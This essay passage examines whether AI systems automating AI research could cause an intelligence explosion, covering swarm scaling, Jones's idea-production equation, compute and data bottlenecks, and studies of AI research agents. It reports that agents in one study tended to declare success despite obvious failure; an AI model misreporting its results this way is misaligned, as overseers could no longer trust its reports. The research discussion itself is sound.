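Training also affects how much a model benefits from helpers. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) reports that letting a model delegate work to helpers, without training it to do so, changed its accuracy on a test of web research from 59% to 58%. After the model was trained to delegate, helpers raised its accuracy from 66.5% to 73.5%. Most agents so far have learned to work alone, so current results may understate what swarms will be able to do.

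A more basic reason not to extend these curves to a whole research programme is that nearly all the experiments add agents to one problem. An AI company has thousands of questions to investigate, and two groups that investigate different questions can produce about twice as much as one. Some of their work will still overlap, because the most promising questions are limited in number and many depend on the answers to others. Understanding AI reports an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that GPT-5.6 Sol swarms lose about as much to overlap as human teams do. If his figures held at a much larger scale, a thousand times as many agents would do only about 30 to 130 times as much work, but that is still far more than Naam's logarithmic curves allow.

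Naam is right that 35,000 copies are not worth 35,000 independent researchers. His evidence is weaker against the claim that a large swarm could speed up AI research several times, because even a swarm that only did existing kinds of work faster would lead to the next model sooner. According to Understanding AI, Brown doubts that swarms will soon speed up AI research a hundredfold but doesn't rule out a threefold speedup.

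### Size against speed

The copies can be in different places. Light in an optical fibre travels about 330 kilometres in the roughly 1.7 milliseconds that the body's fastest nerve fibres would need to carry a signal across a 20-centimetre brain. But it travels only ten centimetres in the half a nanosecond that a processor running at 2 billion cycles a second takes to complete one cycle.

The more often the parts of a machine have to exchange results, the closer together they have to be. A language model with 100 layers that writes 100 tokens a second has a tenth of a millisecond for each layer. Light in fibre travels 20 kilometres in that time. If two sites ten kilometres apart had to exchange results at every layer, the round trip would use up all of that time. This is why companies keep each copy of a large model within one building, on chips with very fast connections.

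Separate copies can be much farther apart. A message takes 20 milliseconds to travel 4,000 kilometres through fibre, and in that time an agent writes two tokens. If agents became a thousand times as fast, each would write 2,000 tokens, or about 1,500 words, before the message arrived. Distance would then start to matter, though colleagues who email each other tolerate far longer delays. *s³* (2026) describes a more immediate problem, which is that agents in a growing swarm compete for the same computers, so some have to wait.

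### Training in several places at once

Training falls between these cases. In the standard method, groups of chips each work on different data, average their proposed changes to the weights as Hinton describes, and then begin the next step together. A step may take several seconds, so a delay of 20 milliseconds hardly matters, but the amount of data the groups must exchange matters a great deal.

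If two distant data centres train a model with a trillion weights together, each has to send 2 trillion bytes per exchange, at two bytes for each proposed change. This takes 160 seconds over a connection that carries 100 billion bits a second. If each training step takes ten seconds and the centres exchange changes after every step, they would spend about 94% of their time waiting. A company can reduce the waiting by paying for more fibre or by exchanging less often. With DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, each site trains its own copy for hundreds of steps before the copies merge. If the sites merged every 500 steps, they would work for 5,000 seconds and then wait for 160, losing about 3% of their time.

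The copies diverge between merges, so a merged update may be less useful than one the sites computed together. The loss seems tolerable, at least for smaller models. In April 2026, *AGI/ASI Frontiers* (2026), a machine-compiled news digest from Observatory Agent Phenomenology, listed a report that Google DeepMind had trained a model called Gemma 4 across four US regions over connections of ordinary internet speed.

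Distributing training across distant data centres lets a company train a larger model, because it can combine more chips than any single site has the electricity to run. It does less to help the company train the same model sooner. Four equal sites could in theory finish one site's 100-day run in 25 days, but training is a sequence of steps, and each step starts from the weights produced by the last. More chips let each step use more data, which reduces the number of steps needed. Beyond a certain amount, the extra data barely improves each step, and the number of steps needed stops falling.

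## Diminishing returns to AI research

A company with a million AI researchers would still slow down if each improvement took much more work to find than the last. Noah Smith, who writes the blog Noahpinion, thinks the dispute depends entirely on whether the difficulty of finding ideas grows faster than AI's ability to find them. Economists have an equation that shows how much harder ideas would have to become to find for progress to slow.

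### Jones's equation

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 to describe technology in general. Applied to AI, it gives the speed at which algorithmic efficiency, A, improves:

rate of improvement in A = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The outcome depends on the two exponents, λ (lambda) and β (beta).

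Lambda (λ) measures how much researchers duplicate or obstruct one another's work. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only 1.4 if λ is 0.5. Toby Ord's figures for AI swarms, in which a thousand times as many agents do 30 to 130 times as much work, correspond to a λ of about 0.5 to 0.7.

Beta (β) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. If β is 0, a research staff of fixed size can keep efficiency growing by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the percentage halves each time efficiency doubles, so the staff adds the same amount of efficiency every year.

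Whenever β is above 0, steady percentage growth requires more and more researchers, because L^λ has to grow as fast as A^β. If research input doubles every year, efficiency doubles λ/β times a year. This ratio is called the returns to research, or r. Each doubling of research input brings two doublings of efficiency if r is 2, and half a doubling, or a 41% gain, if r is 0.5.

### When AI does the research

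So far people have supplied the labour. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows what changes when AI supplies all of it. The amount of AI labour is then the compute devoted to research, C, multiplied by A, since software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Putting C × A in place of L gives

rate of improvement in A = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

If the company buys no more chips, C stays constant and the percentage growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β). Higher efficiency lets the company run more researchers, which raises growth through λ, but the problems that remain are harder, which lowers growth through β. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, that is, if r exceeds 1.

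Suppose λ − β is 0.2. Each time efficiency doubles, the growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.2, or 1.15, so the next doubling takes 0.87 times as long. If λ − β is −0.2, it takes 1.15 times as long. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year:

| λ − β | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 5th | 10th | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12 months | 10.4 | 9.1 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 5.8 years |
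| 0 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 10 years |
| −0.2 | 12 months | 13.8 | 15.8 | 20.9 | 41.8 | 20.2 years |

In the top row, infinitely many doublings would take only 7.7 years. In the bottom row, the AI does all the research and efficiency still rises a thousandfold, but the rise takes two decades.

The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but not how sharply. With λ at 1 and β at 0.8, r is 1.25 and each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last. With λ at 0.25 and β at 0.2, r is again 1.25, but each doubling takes 0.97 times as long, and people might not notice the acceleration for years.

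The equation also makes assumptions that favor an intelligence explosion. It treats efficiency in training a model and efficiency in running it as the same thing, though a company can improve one without the other. It assumes that every gain speeds up further research immediately, though models arrive in separate generations, and it leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments.

### What other industries show

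Before Jones, the economist Paul Romer assumed that a constant number of researchers would keep an economy growing at a constant rate, which makes β zero. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It’s Not Ideas* describes the evidence against this assumption: the number of researchers in the United States has risen 23-fold since 1930, while economic growth has stayed flat or fallen.

That figure comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020), who compared research effort with results across industries, products and firms. Everywhere they looked, effort was rising and its productivity was falling. An OECD publication explains that they measured effort by dividing total research and development spending by a scientist's wage, rather than by counting scientists. A firm that spends $10 million and pays its scientists $200,000 therefore counts as having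 50 researchers, even if half the money went on equipment.

The best-known example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is the 18-fold rise in the research effort behind Moore's law, which Thorstad cited in arguing against Bostrom. An article in the magazine Asterisk disputes the paper's conclusion about ideas but calls this example perhaps its most compelling evidence.

But the same figures imply a high r. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. Research effort rose 18-fold, which is just over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore produced roughly five doublings in the number of transistors, which puts r at around 5. Ideas in the chip industry did get harder to find, but not nearly fast enough to stop a feedback loop if denser chips had been able to do the research themselves.

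If ideas are getting harder to find, β is above zero, but progress can still accelerate as long as β is below λ. People who argue that this trend rules out an explosion often overlook that possibility.

The same calculation gives a much lower figure for the whole economy. A 23-fold rise in researchers is about 4.5 doublings. If US productivity grew by roughly 1.5% a year, it doubled less than twice in that time, so r was about 0.4. We therefore can't infer from other industries whether r is above or below 1 for AI research.

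### Estimates for software and AI

In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) compared ways of estimating r and applied them to US productivity, computer chess and several other kinds of software. The simplest method divides the growth rate of output by the growth rate of input. More elaborate methods fit Jones's equation to the data and allow for random shocks.

The chess estimate is based on Stockfish, a free program whose developers have steadily reduced the computing power it needs to play at a given strength. Its efficiency jumped in 2020, when the developers added a neural network, so an estimate using data only through 2019 would have missed that improvement.

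Cunningham and colleagues report that this survey and the 2025 study by Eth and Davidson agree that progress in software and AI algorithms would not accelerate if research labour were held constant. This implies that β is above zero, but not that r is below 1, because research labour would grow along with efficiency in an intelligence explosion.

For their own calculation, Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1, exactly on the threshold. They took an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples every year and assumed that research input, which combines people and compute, also triples. They also list other estimates of how fast efficiency grows. The next table shows the r that each would imply, first if research input doubles every year and then if it triples:

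| Yearly growth in efficiency | What the estimate covers | r if input doubles | r if input triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Initial training of small models | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| 2.5-fold | Initial training of the largest models | 1.3 | 0.83 |
| 3-fold | Initial training | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | The whole process of making a model | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | The whole process of making a model | 3.3 | 2.1 |

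The estimates of r range from well below 1 to more than 3, and they cover the period before AI did much of the research. OpenAI has said that the share of its research compute used for AI coding grew a hundredfold in the six months to July 2026, so research input may now be growing much faster. If efficiency is not also improving correspondingly faster, r is lower than these estimates.

In autumn 2026 the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a more sceptical conclusion. According to Noahpinion, they found that AI progress had accelerated but that each unit of it cost more than the last. They also estimated an economic model of the feedback loop and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely than if β were zero, but r can be far above 1 even when the cost per unit rises, as happened with computer chips.

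### Why r is hard to measure

Estimates of r depend on whose work counts as input. For chess programs, the input could be the few people who write the best ones or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. If the small group grew tenfold while the large one doubled, the estimate of r would be more than three times as high with the large group as with the small one.

Bloom and colleagues gave up on one promising case, the falling price of light, because they could not work out which research to include. Better generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed to the fall. Spending is also an imperfect measure of research effort, because companies that compete for the same researchers drive up pay. Doubling the budget may then buy much less than twice the research, which could account for part of the rising cost that Garicano and Imas found.

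Erdil and colleagues report that in many fields, no measure of research input explains the data significantly better than assuming that research effort has no effect. Nobody believes this assumption, so the data must be too sparse or noisy to show the effect.

The output is no easier to measure, because nobody observes algorithmic efficiency directly. Researchers either choose one test and track how much compute it takes to pass, or build a statistical model that averages over many systems. A new method may save a large model far more compute than a small one, as the first two rows of the table suggest, so A may have no single correct value.

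If input and efficiency both grow at constant rates, even perfect data would determine only the ratio λ/β, not λ or β separately. The sharpness of any acceleration depends on the difference between them. Erdil and colleagues cite two reviews of studies from across the economy. One found that ideas get harder to find only slowly, and the other found strongly diminishing returns to having more researchers work at the same time. If AI research is similar, λ and β are both small and the difference between them can't be large, so progress would speed up or slow down gradually.

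### Research that AI can't reach

Jones's equation describes the state of a technology with a single number, so a 1% gain from an AI counts the same as a 1% gain from a person. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, argue that this leaves out the main limitation of current AI agents. They compare research to picking apples with the help of a robot that is cheap and quick but can reach only the lower branches. If h is the share of apples within its reach, then

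share of apples remaining = h × e^(−human effort − robot effort) + (1 − h) × e^(−human effort)

Here effort is spending multiplied by the rate of finding unpicked apples per dollar. The second term doesn't include robot effort, so the robot can't pick the upper apples on any budget.

Take a tree with 1,000 apples, 400 of them within the robot's reach. Suppose that $1,000 of human work finds just under 10% of the remaining apples, and that the robot searches ten times as fast for the same money:

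| Total spending | Apples left, people only | Apples left, robot only | Apples left, $1,800 on the robot and the rest on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 607 | 603 | 484 |
| $10,000 | 368 | 600 | 293 |
| $20,000 | 135 | 600 | 108 |

With a budget of $1,000, the robot leaves 747 apples unpicked, while people leave 905. At about $5,000 they leave the same number, and spending another $5,000 on the robot would get only three more apples. This is why running an agent twice doesn't double the result. The best plan is to spend about $1,800 on the robot first and then switch to people.

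In this model, each new generation of AI brings a jump in progress, and then research returns to its old pace. Jones's equation instead predicts a lasting change in the growth rate. Cunningham and Shetty expect progress to look smooth in practice because companies release new models so often. As of March 2026, they estimate that agents could contribute the equivalent of between a week and a month of professional work on a well-studied problem.

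They support this view with many examples of AI making shallow improvements. Andrej Karpathy had an AI agent try about 700 changes to a small training program over two days. It kept around 20, mostly adjustments to settings, which together made training about 11% faster. In a public contest to speed up training, a human contributor cut the time by 21% with Muon, a new method for adjusting a model's weights that developers of much larger models have since adopted. Two AI contributions to the same contest each cut training time by about 1%, one by calling faster library functions and the other by merging two operations on the chip.

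Some of the AI results are larger. Google's AlphaEvolve made an important part of the training code for its Gemini models 23% faster. AI can also quickly become able to solve harder problems. Cunningham and Shetty quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who said that AI had helped solve about fifty of Paul Erdős's open problems but that some six hundred remained. A few months later, OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is a hard problem.

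In a second version of the model, picking apples makes the robot taller. Suppose that every 100 apples add a metre to its reach. If each further metre of the tree holds 120 apples, a gain of one metre leads to another of 1.2 metres, then 1.44, and so on. If each metre holds 80 apples, the gains shrink to 0.8 metres, then 0.64, and the robot never grows more than five metres in total. Whether AI research sustains itself therefore depends on how many discoveries lie just beyond the reach of current models. The number of easier discoveries makes no difference, since they have already been made.

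### The NanoGPT study

In July 2026 Cunningham, Shetty and two colleagues published a measure called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an AI agent and human researchers would make equal progress (METR, 2026). In the apple example, the horizon is about $5,000.

They applied the method to the NanoGPT speedrun, the contest in which Muon appeared. Contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as quickly as possible on eight chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 records cut the time from about 45 minutes to less than two.

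To find out how much human work this progress took, METR interviewed two leading contributors. They had spent about 142 hours on six records that together improved the time by 9.8%. METR also had an AI model estimate the effort behind every record, then raised its estimates because they were too low for the six known cases. The result was about 16 hours of work per 1% improvement, or $2,500 at $150 an hour, and about $250,000 for the whole contest.

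The agents started from a record of 85.56 seconds set in March 2026. Each had up to $10,000 to spend over five days, including the cost of chips. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The other four models had expenditure horizons of $600 to $3,300. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5% faster. At METR's rate, $10,000 of human work would have made it about 4% faster.

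The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the ideas from the two best agents but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, largely different combinations of a few settings. Its best idea was more substantial. It used the timing logs to find that loading the data was slow, then rewrote that part of the program.

The dollar figures depend heavily on what METR assumes about human costs:

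| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

On any of these assumptions, the agents contributed little compared with the $250,000 of human effort. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because earlier AI contributions had already used up some of the easy gains and because most of the agents' costs came from wasteful experiments. The study also tested agents working alone, and a person working with an agent might do better than either alone. The Decoder notes that the study left out newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

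The human half of the study gives more support to the case for an explosion. As the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half, the cost of each 1% improvement hardly changed. This means that β in Jones's equation was close to zero, so r, which is λ divided by β, would be very high.

METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. Earlier in the contest, when people could still borrow known techniques from elsewhere, a 1% improvement cost only about $200. Both contributors said that ideas were running out while their own tools and intuition improved. Ideas may therefore have been getting harder to find even though the cost held steady, and the estimates of people's time are too rough to settle the matter.

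### Smarter researchers instead of more of them

The usual estimates of r come from human research, where effort grew because companies hired more people rather than because researchers became much more intelligent. More intelligent AI researchers might find ideas that no number of ordinary researchers would.

Ord points out that a model in which L is compute multiplied by efficiency describes an explosion of labour, not of intelligence. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, because a company could also use its AI researchers to make the next AI smarter, and would presumably do so if that worked better.

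If r is 0.8, more copies of the AI researchers would not be enough on their own to accelerate progress. Progress would still accelerate if each doubling of efficiency also made each copy at least 19% more productive, because research labour would then grow by a factor of about 2.4 per doubling instead of 2.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate a rough exchange rate between improving an AI model and running more copies of it. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that the research institute Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Based on estimates derived from 2023 research, one extra point is worth as much as running 16% to 35% more copies. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, so each copy would be worth between 11 and 120 copies of the older model. The wide range shows how uncertain the exchange rate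 is, and the underlying studies used different tasks and older models. A fixed exchange rate also assumes that enough copies of a weak model can always match a strong one, which is false in the apple-picking model.

Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to become far better than people at AI research. He argues that this work resembles mathematics, because a computer can check the results and much of the progress comes from persistence and from connecting ideas in neighbouring fields. In other subjects with checkable answers, such as programming contests, AI went from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years. The comparison is strongest for tasks like the NanoGPT speedrun, where a test takes two minutes. Checking a change to the way a company trains its largest models can take months and millions of dollars, so AI would get far less practice at making such changes.

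How much intelligence helps also depends on how good ideas are distributed. In *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, Cunningham (2025) describes innovation as a search for the highest point in a landscape. If the heights are random, intelligence doesn't help, because the only way to find out how good an idea is is to test it. If the landscape has a hidden structure, a researcher who understands it can skip most of the tests. For example, finding the best of 10,000 possible settings takes 10,000 tests if there is no pattern. If performance rises steadily to a single peak and then falls, a researcher can find the peak in about 28 tests by repeatedly comparing two neighbouring settings in the middle of the remaining range and discarding the half on the side of the worse one.

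NanoGPT contributors have set records both by analysis and by trial and error. One contributor studied the model's behavior for about 20 hours before forming a hypothesis that turned out to be right. For another record, a contributor spent three days over Christmas trying around 30 ideas, only one of which worked. A smarter researcher could have saved most of those three days only if it had been possible to tell in advance which idea would work.

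## Shortages of computing power, data and human judgement

The contributor who tried 30 ideas over Christmas could do so because each test took only minutes on eight chips. A realistic test at an AI company may occupy thousands of chips for days. A million automated researchers would have plenty of ideas but would have to share the same machines. They might also run short of useful training data, or the judgement to tell which questions are worth pursuing. Any of these shortages could keep progress from accelerating even if r, the returns to research, is above 1.

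### Complements and substitutes

Suppose a company has 1,000 chips and testing an idea takes ten of them for a day, so it can test 100 ideas a day. Ten researchers who each have ten ideas a day keep all the chips busy. With a thousand times as many researchers, the company has 100,000 ideas a day but can still test only 100. It gains only if the researchers can tell beforehand which 100 are the best.

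Economists call two inputs complements if a large increase in one adds little output without more of the other, and substitutes if one can largely replace the other. Compute and researchers would be substitutes if careful thought could replace most experiments. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace the other. It is the percentage by which a cost-minimising company changes the ratio of the two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If the elasticity is below 1, the inputs are complements, and a fixed amount of one limits output however much the company has of the other, while at 1 or above there is no such limit.

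The table shows how much faster research would go with more researchers and the same compute, if both inputs count equally at the start:

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times the researchers | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions, as in the example) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | No limit |

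The second row matches a formula that Tom Davidson examines in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* The formula implies that an unlimited supply of superintelligent AIs would make AI software improve at most about 30 times as fast as it does today. That limit is high enough to allow ten years of progress at today's pace in four months.

The history of the field gives some reason to doubt that the ceiling is much lower. Compute per researcher has grown by orders of magnitude. If compute and researchers were strong complements, the extra compute should long ago have become nearly useless for lack of people. But researchers may need experiments close in size to the leading models, which have themselves grown enormously. In that case, the number of experiments each researcher can run may have changed much less than compute per researcher.

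### What company budgets suggest

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers from how companies responded to prices. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over this period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies raised compute per employee more than in proportion to this change, compute and people are substitutes.

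The first calculation gave an elasticity of 2.58, which makes computing power and researchers strong substitutes. For the second, Whitfill and Wu counted experiments near the size of the leading models instead of raw compute. The price of one such experiment had risen even faster than wages. This calculation gave an estimate of −0.10. An elasticity can't be negative in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that researchers and experiments have to be used in fixed proportions.

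The two results lead to opposite conclusions about whether software alone could drive an explosion. If the inputs are substitutes, progress accelerates when r exceeds 1, as before. If they are complements, the growing AI workforce soon stops making a difference, and progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as the field advances. But if ideas did get easier to find, human researchers could have caused an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

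The available data don't show which of the two estimates is right. Companies don't publish how much compute they use for research each year, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of their training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this assumption fixes the number of large experiments a company can run, and the second estimate depends heavily on it. The first estimate is sensitive to how they calculated the price of compute. A different method lowered it to 0.89, on the other side of the threshold, though they describe the results as similar.

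Better algorithms could also relieve the shortage, because a company that needs half the compute to reach a given result can run twice as many tests on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu leave this effect out of the second calculation because the leading model improves as well, so an experiment of comparable size still takes as many chips as before. That is right if researchers have to test ideas on something close to the best current model, but if last year's model is good enough, the number of useful experiments grows along with efficiency.

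In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) work out the middle case, where the elasticity is exactly 1. They estimate that AI companies spend about two thirds of their research money on compute and one third on people. In this case, an input's share of spending shows how much it contributes, so doubling labour without adding compute raises research output by only 26%. Progress then accelerates only if r is above 3. All of Ho and Whitfill's own estimates of r fall short, and so do nine of the ten in the previous section's table.

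Labour accounts for an unusually small share of spending on AI research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites figures that put labour at about 70% of all American research and development spending. With that share, r would only have to exceed about 1.4. Automating researchers may therefore do less for AI than for fields where people are the main expense.

Ho and Whitfill have little trust in these calculations, including their own, and propose experiments instead. A company could assign compute budgets to its researchers at random and compare how much progress they make. It could also check how often methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving randomly chosen teams extra labour as well as extra compute, using AI agents for the labour to save money. They add that asking research managers what they could do with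 twice the staff or twice the chips would be cheaper still. But checking whether a method works at the largest scale takes as much compute as training a leading model, so only a few companies could do it.

### Algorithms that only pay off at scale

Even a discovery that took no resources to find may be of little use without more compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated which inventions produced an estimated 22,000-fold rise in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern language model, undid its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the improvements they tested, including the switch to the modern type of network, made training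 only about eight times as efficient.

They then compared networks of different sizes. Before 2017, most language models were LSTMs, which process text one word at a time and carry a memory forward. The Transformer, the design behind today's models, processes all the words at once during training. Its advantage over the LSTM grew with compute. It was about eight times as efficient at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Extrapolating the trend, Gundlach and colleagues estimated an advantage of roughly 77 times at 2017 levels of compute, and 352 times for an early version of the Transformer at 2023 levels.

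A second improvement also mattered more as models grew. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found that developers had been building networks too large for the amount of text they trained on. Dividing the same compute more evenly between network size and text made training about 3.7 times as efficient at 2023 levels of compute. Gundlach and colleagues can account for a total gain of 3,360-fold, or nearly twelve doublings, of which more than ten came from the Transformer and this better balance.

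The extrapolation goes far beyond the experiments, in which the largest network had 29 million weights, about a six-thousandth as many as GPT-3. Small errors in the slopes could therefore change the totals greatly. The study also left out both experiments on data and everything that companies have invented since 2023.

If the result is roughly right, it also casts doubt on estimates of r. Suppose a company trains one model a year, using the same algorithm but more compute each time. Its measured algorithmic efficiency rises by about 63% a year if the baseline is an LSTM, because the algorithm's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale, but doesn't rise at all if the baseline is an ordinary Transformer. Someone who calculated r from the 63% figure would mistake the effect of added compute for research progress.

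A shortage of compute could also cause researchers to miss good ideas. Some methods may show little benefit in small tests, or even make results worse, and help only in large runs. Josephson (2025) similarly concluded in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the improvements that help most at scale take the most compute to find and validate.

Cunningham and colleagues accept that past progress favoured large training runs, but they suggest this happened because companies expected to have more compute every year and looked for methods that would make good use of it. Companies had little reason to look for methods suited to small runs, and they could not have tested designs that needed far more chips than anyone owned. If compute stopped growing, AI researchers could turn to methods that get more out of a fixed amount, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

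The NanoGPT speedrun lends this some support. Using only eight chips, its contestants made training roughly five times as fast each year, compared with the 1.5-fold yearly gain in efficiency that Gundlach and colleagues estimate for small models. But some of the gains came from borrowed techniques or from running the same calculations faster. The contest shows that a deliberate search at small scale can find large improvements, but it's much weaker evidence that such a search could lead to superintelligence.

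### Data

Some of the progress that researchers attribute to better algorithms may come from better data. They usually estimate algorithmic progress as the improvement that compute doesn't explain, so they count gains from cleaner training text along with gains from better training methods. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 essay in which Beren Millidge argued that most algorithmic progress is data progress.

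Some kinds of data could limit an intelligence explosion more than others. Developers can improve the text used for initial training by filtering out low-quality material, but they can do most of that only once. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study in which a carefully filtered dataset made training ten times as efficient. The older web datasets in that study mostly differed in efficiency by no more than a factor of three. For the later stages of training, companies can keep making new practice problems, and AI can help make them. Dwarkesh Patel expects automated engineers to produce tens of thousands of times as many practice environments as companies have now.

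This works best for problems whose answers a computer can check. A model can't learn how patients respond to a new treatment, or whether a business plan succeeds over two years, by practising in a data centre. Someone has to collect that information, and can do so only as fast as events happen. Better algorithms may reduce the need for it. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2024 study which concluded that most algorithmic progress lets a model learn more from the same data. Millidge disagrees with that study about past progress. Controlled experiments on data, which Ho and Whitfill also propose, would be the most direct way to settle this.

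### The parts of research that AI does worst

Charles Jones, who devised the equation in the previous section, compares many kinds of work to a chain with weak links. Excellent results on most tasks can't make up for poor results on one that every project needs. By the reasoning behind Amdahl's law, if people still have to do a tenth of the work, research can go only about ten times as fast.

But the weak links can change as AI improves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a model in which research tasks are complements and only people can do some of them. More advanced technology has two effects: the same chips do more AI research, and the share of tasks that need a person shrinks. The first effect alone soon reaches the ceiling on the speedup, but the second raises that ceiling, from ten times to twenty if the human share falls from a tenth to a twentieth.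 The model leaves out shortages of training and experimental compute, so it covers only whether AI can replace human thinking.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions that had no automatic score, to find out which tasks AI still does badly. The questions came from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model that analyses tables of data is given unfamiliar data. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, additional chips for experiments and access to the internet. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as if for the conference. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave one paper a 2 and the other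 a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They read the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to fix only one bug in the software that ran the agents. Before the experiment, nine of the eleven study collaborators who made a prediction had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The agents' first hypotheses were also reasonable, and similar to those the human authors had started with.

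When early tests went badly, the agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within about ten hours and never went back to them. They had tried these ideas only on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The agents also consulted an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. Instead of starting again, the agents added qualifications to their claims, and they finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. One human reviewer complained of a "proof by example" fallacy, because the agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no working signal existed.

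The AI reviewer raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but mixed them with many minor ones. If AI can reliably tell good research from bad, companies could use its judgements to train better AI researchers. The experiment doesn't show whether AI can do this, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in different software and saw nearly all the same failures. But they could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had limited the model's ability to do advanced AI research.

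Trehan and Chopra (2026) had found similar problems a few months earlier in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*. They set up six AI agents to carry out research projects from start to finish. Three of the four projects failed, and the fourth produced a paper for a conference that required an AI as first author. The agents showed poor judgement in designing experiments and tended to declare success despite obvious failure. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues made the opposite mistake of dropping strong claims too readily, but they reported negative results honestly. Agents in both studies chose experiments poorly, but the set-ups were too different to show a trend.

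Companies may not need much of this kind of research. Kirgis and colleagues point out that nobody knows how much of the progress at the leading companies depends on answering open-ended questions, and how much on improving performance on measurable targets, which agents already do well.

### Progress in some abilities but not others

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. The feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research needs only the narrow ones. AI could therefore keep getting better at making training efficient while improving much more slowly at medicine or management, where good data are scarce. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. It might bring a series of breakthroughs in mathematics and software but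 leave most other work little changed.

Even a narrow acceleration may end early. Suppose that AI can improve the processes that account for half the cost of training, but not the rest. If it makes that half ten times as efficient, training as a whole becomes 1.8 times as efficient, and further improvements to that half can never make training more than twice as efficient. Progress would therefore speed up only temporarily, even if the processes that AI can improve, unlike kernels, have no efficiency limit of their own.

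Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making finished models run faster, and less in inventing new network designs. AI would then be weakest at the kind of invention that has mattered most, if Gundlach and colleagues are right that the change from LSTMs to Transformers supplied 72% of the doublings they could account for.

Patel's comparison of AI research with mathematics is a direct reply to this, because mathematics also seemed to demand rare insight. He notes that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and that three years later OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes result. To solve a hard problem, an AI has to pick a promising approach and abandon it when it fails, which the research agents did badly. Practice on problems with checkable answers may have taught models to do this in mathematics.

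Large training runs are too slow and expensive for that much practice. For new designs whose benefits appear only at scale, Patel's argument therefore depends on whether judgement gained through cheap practice also applies to decisions about large runs.

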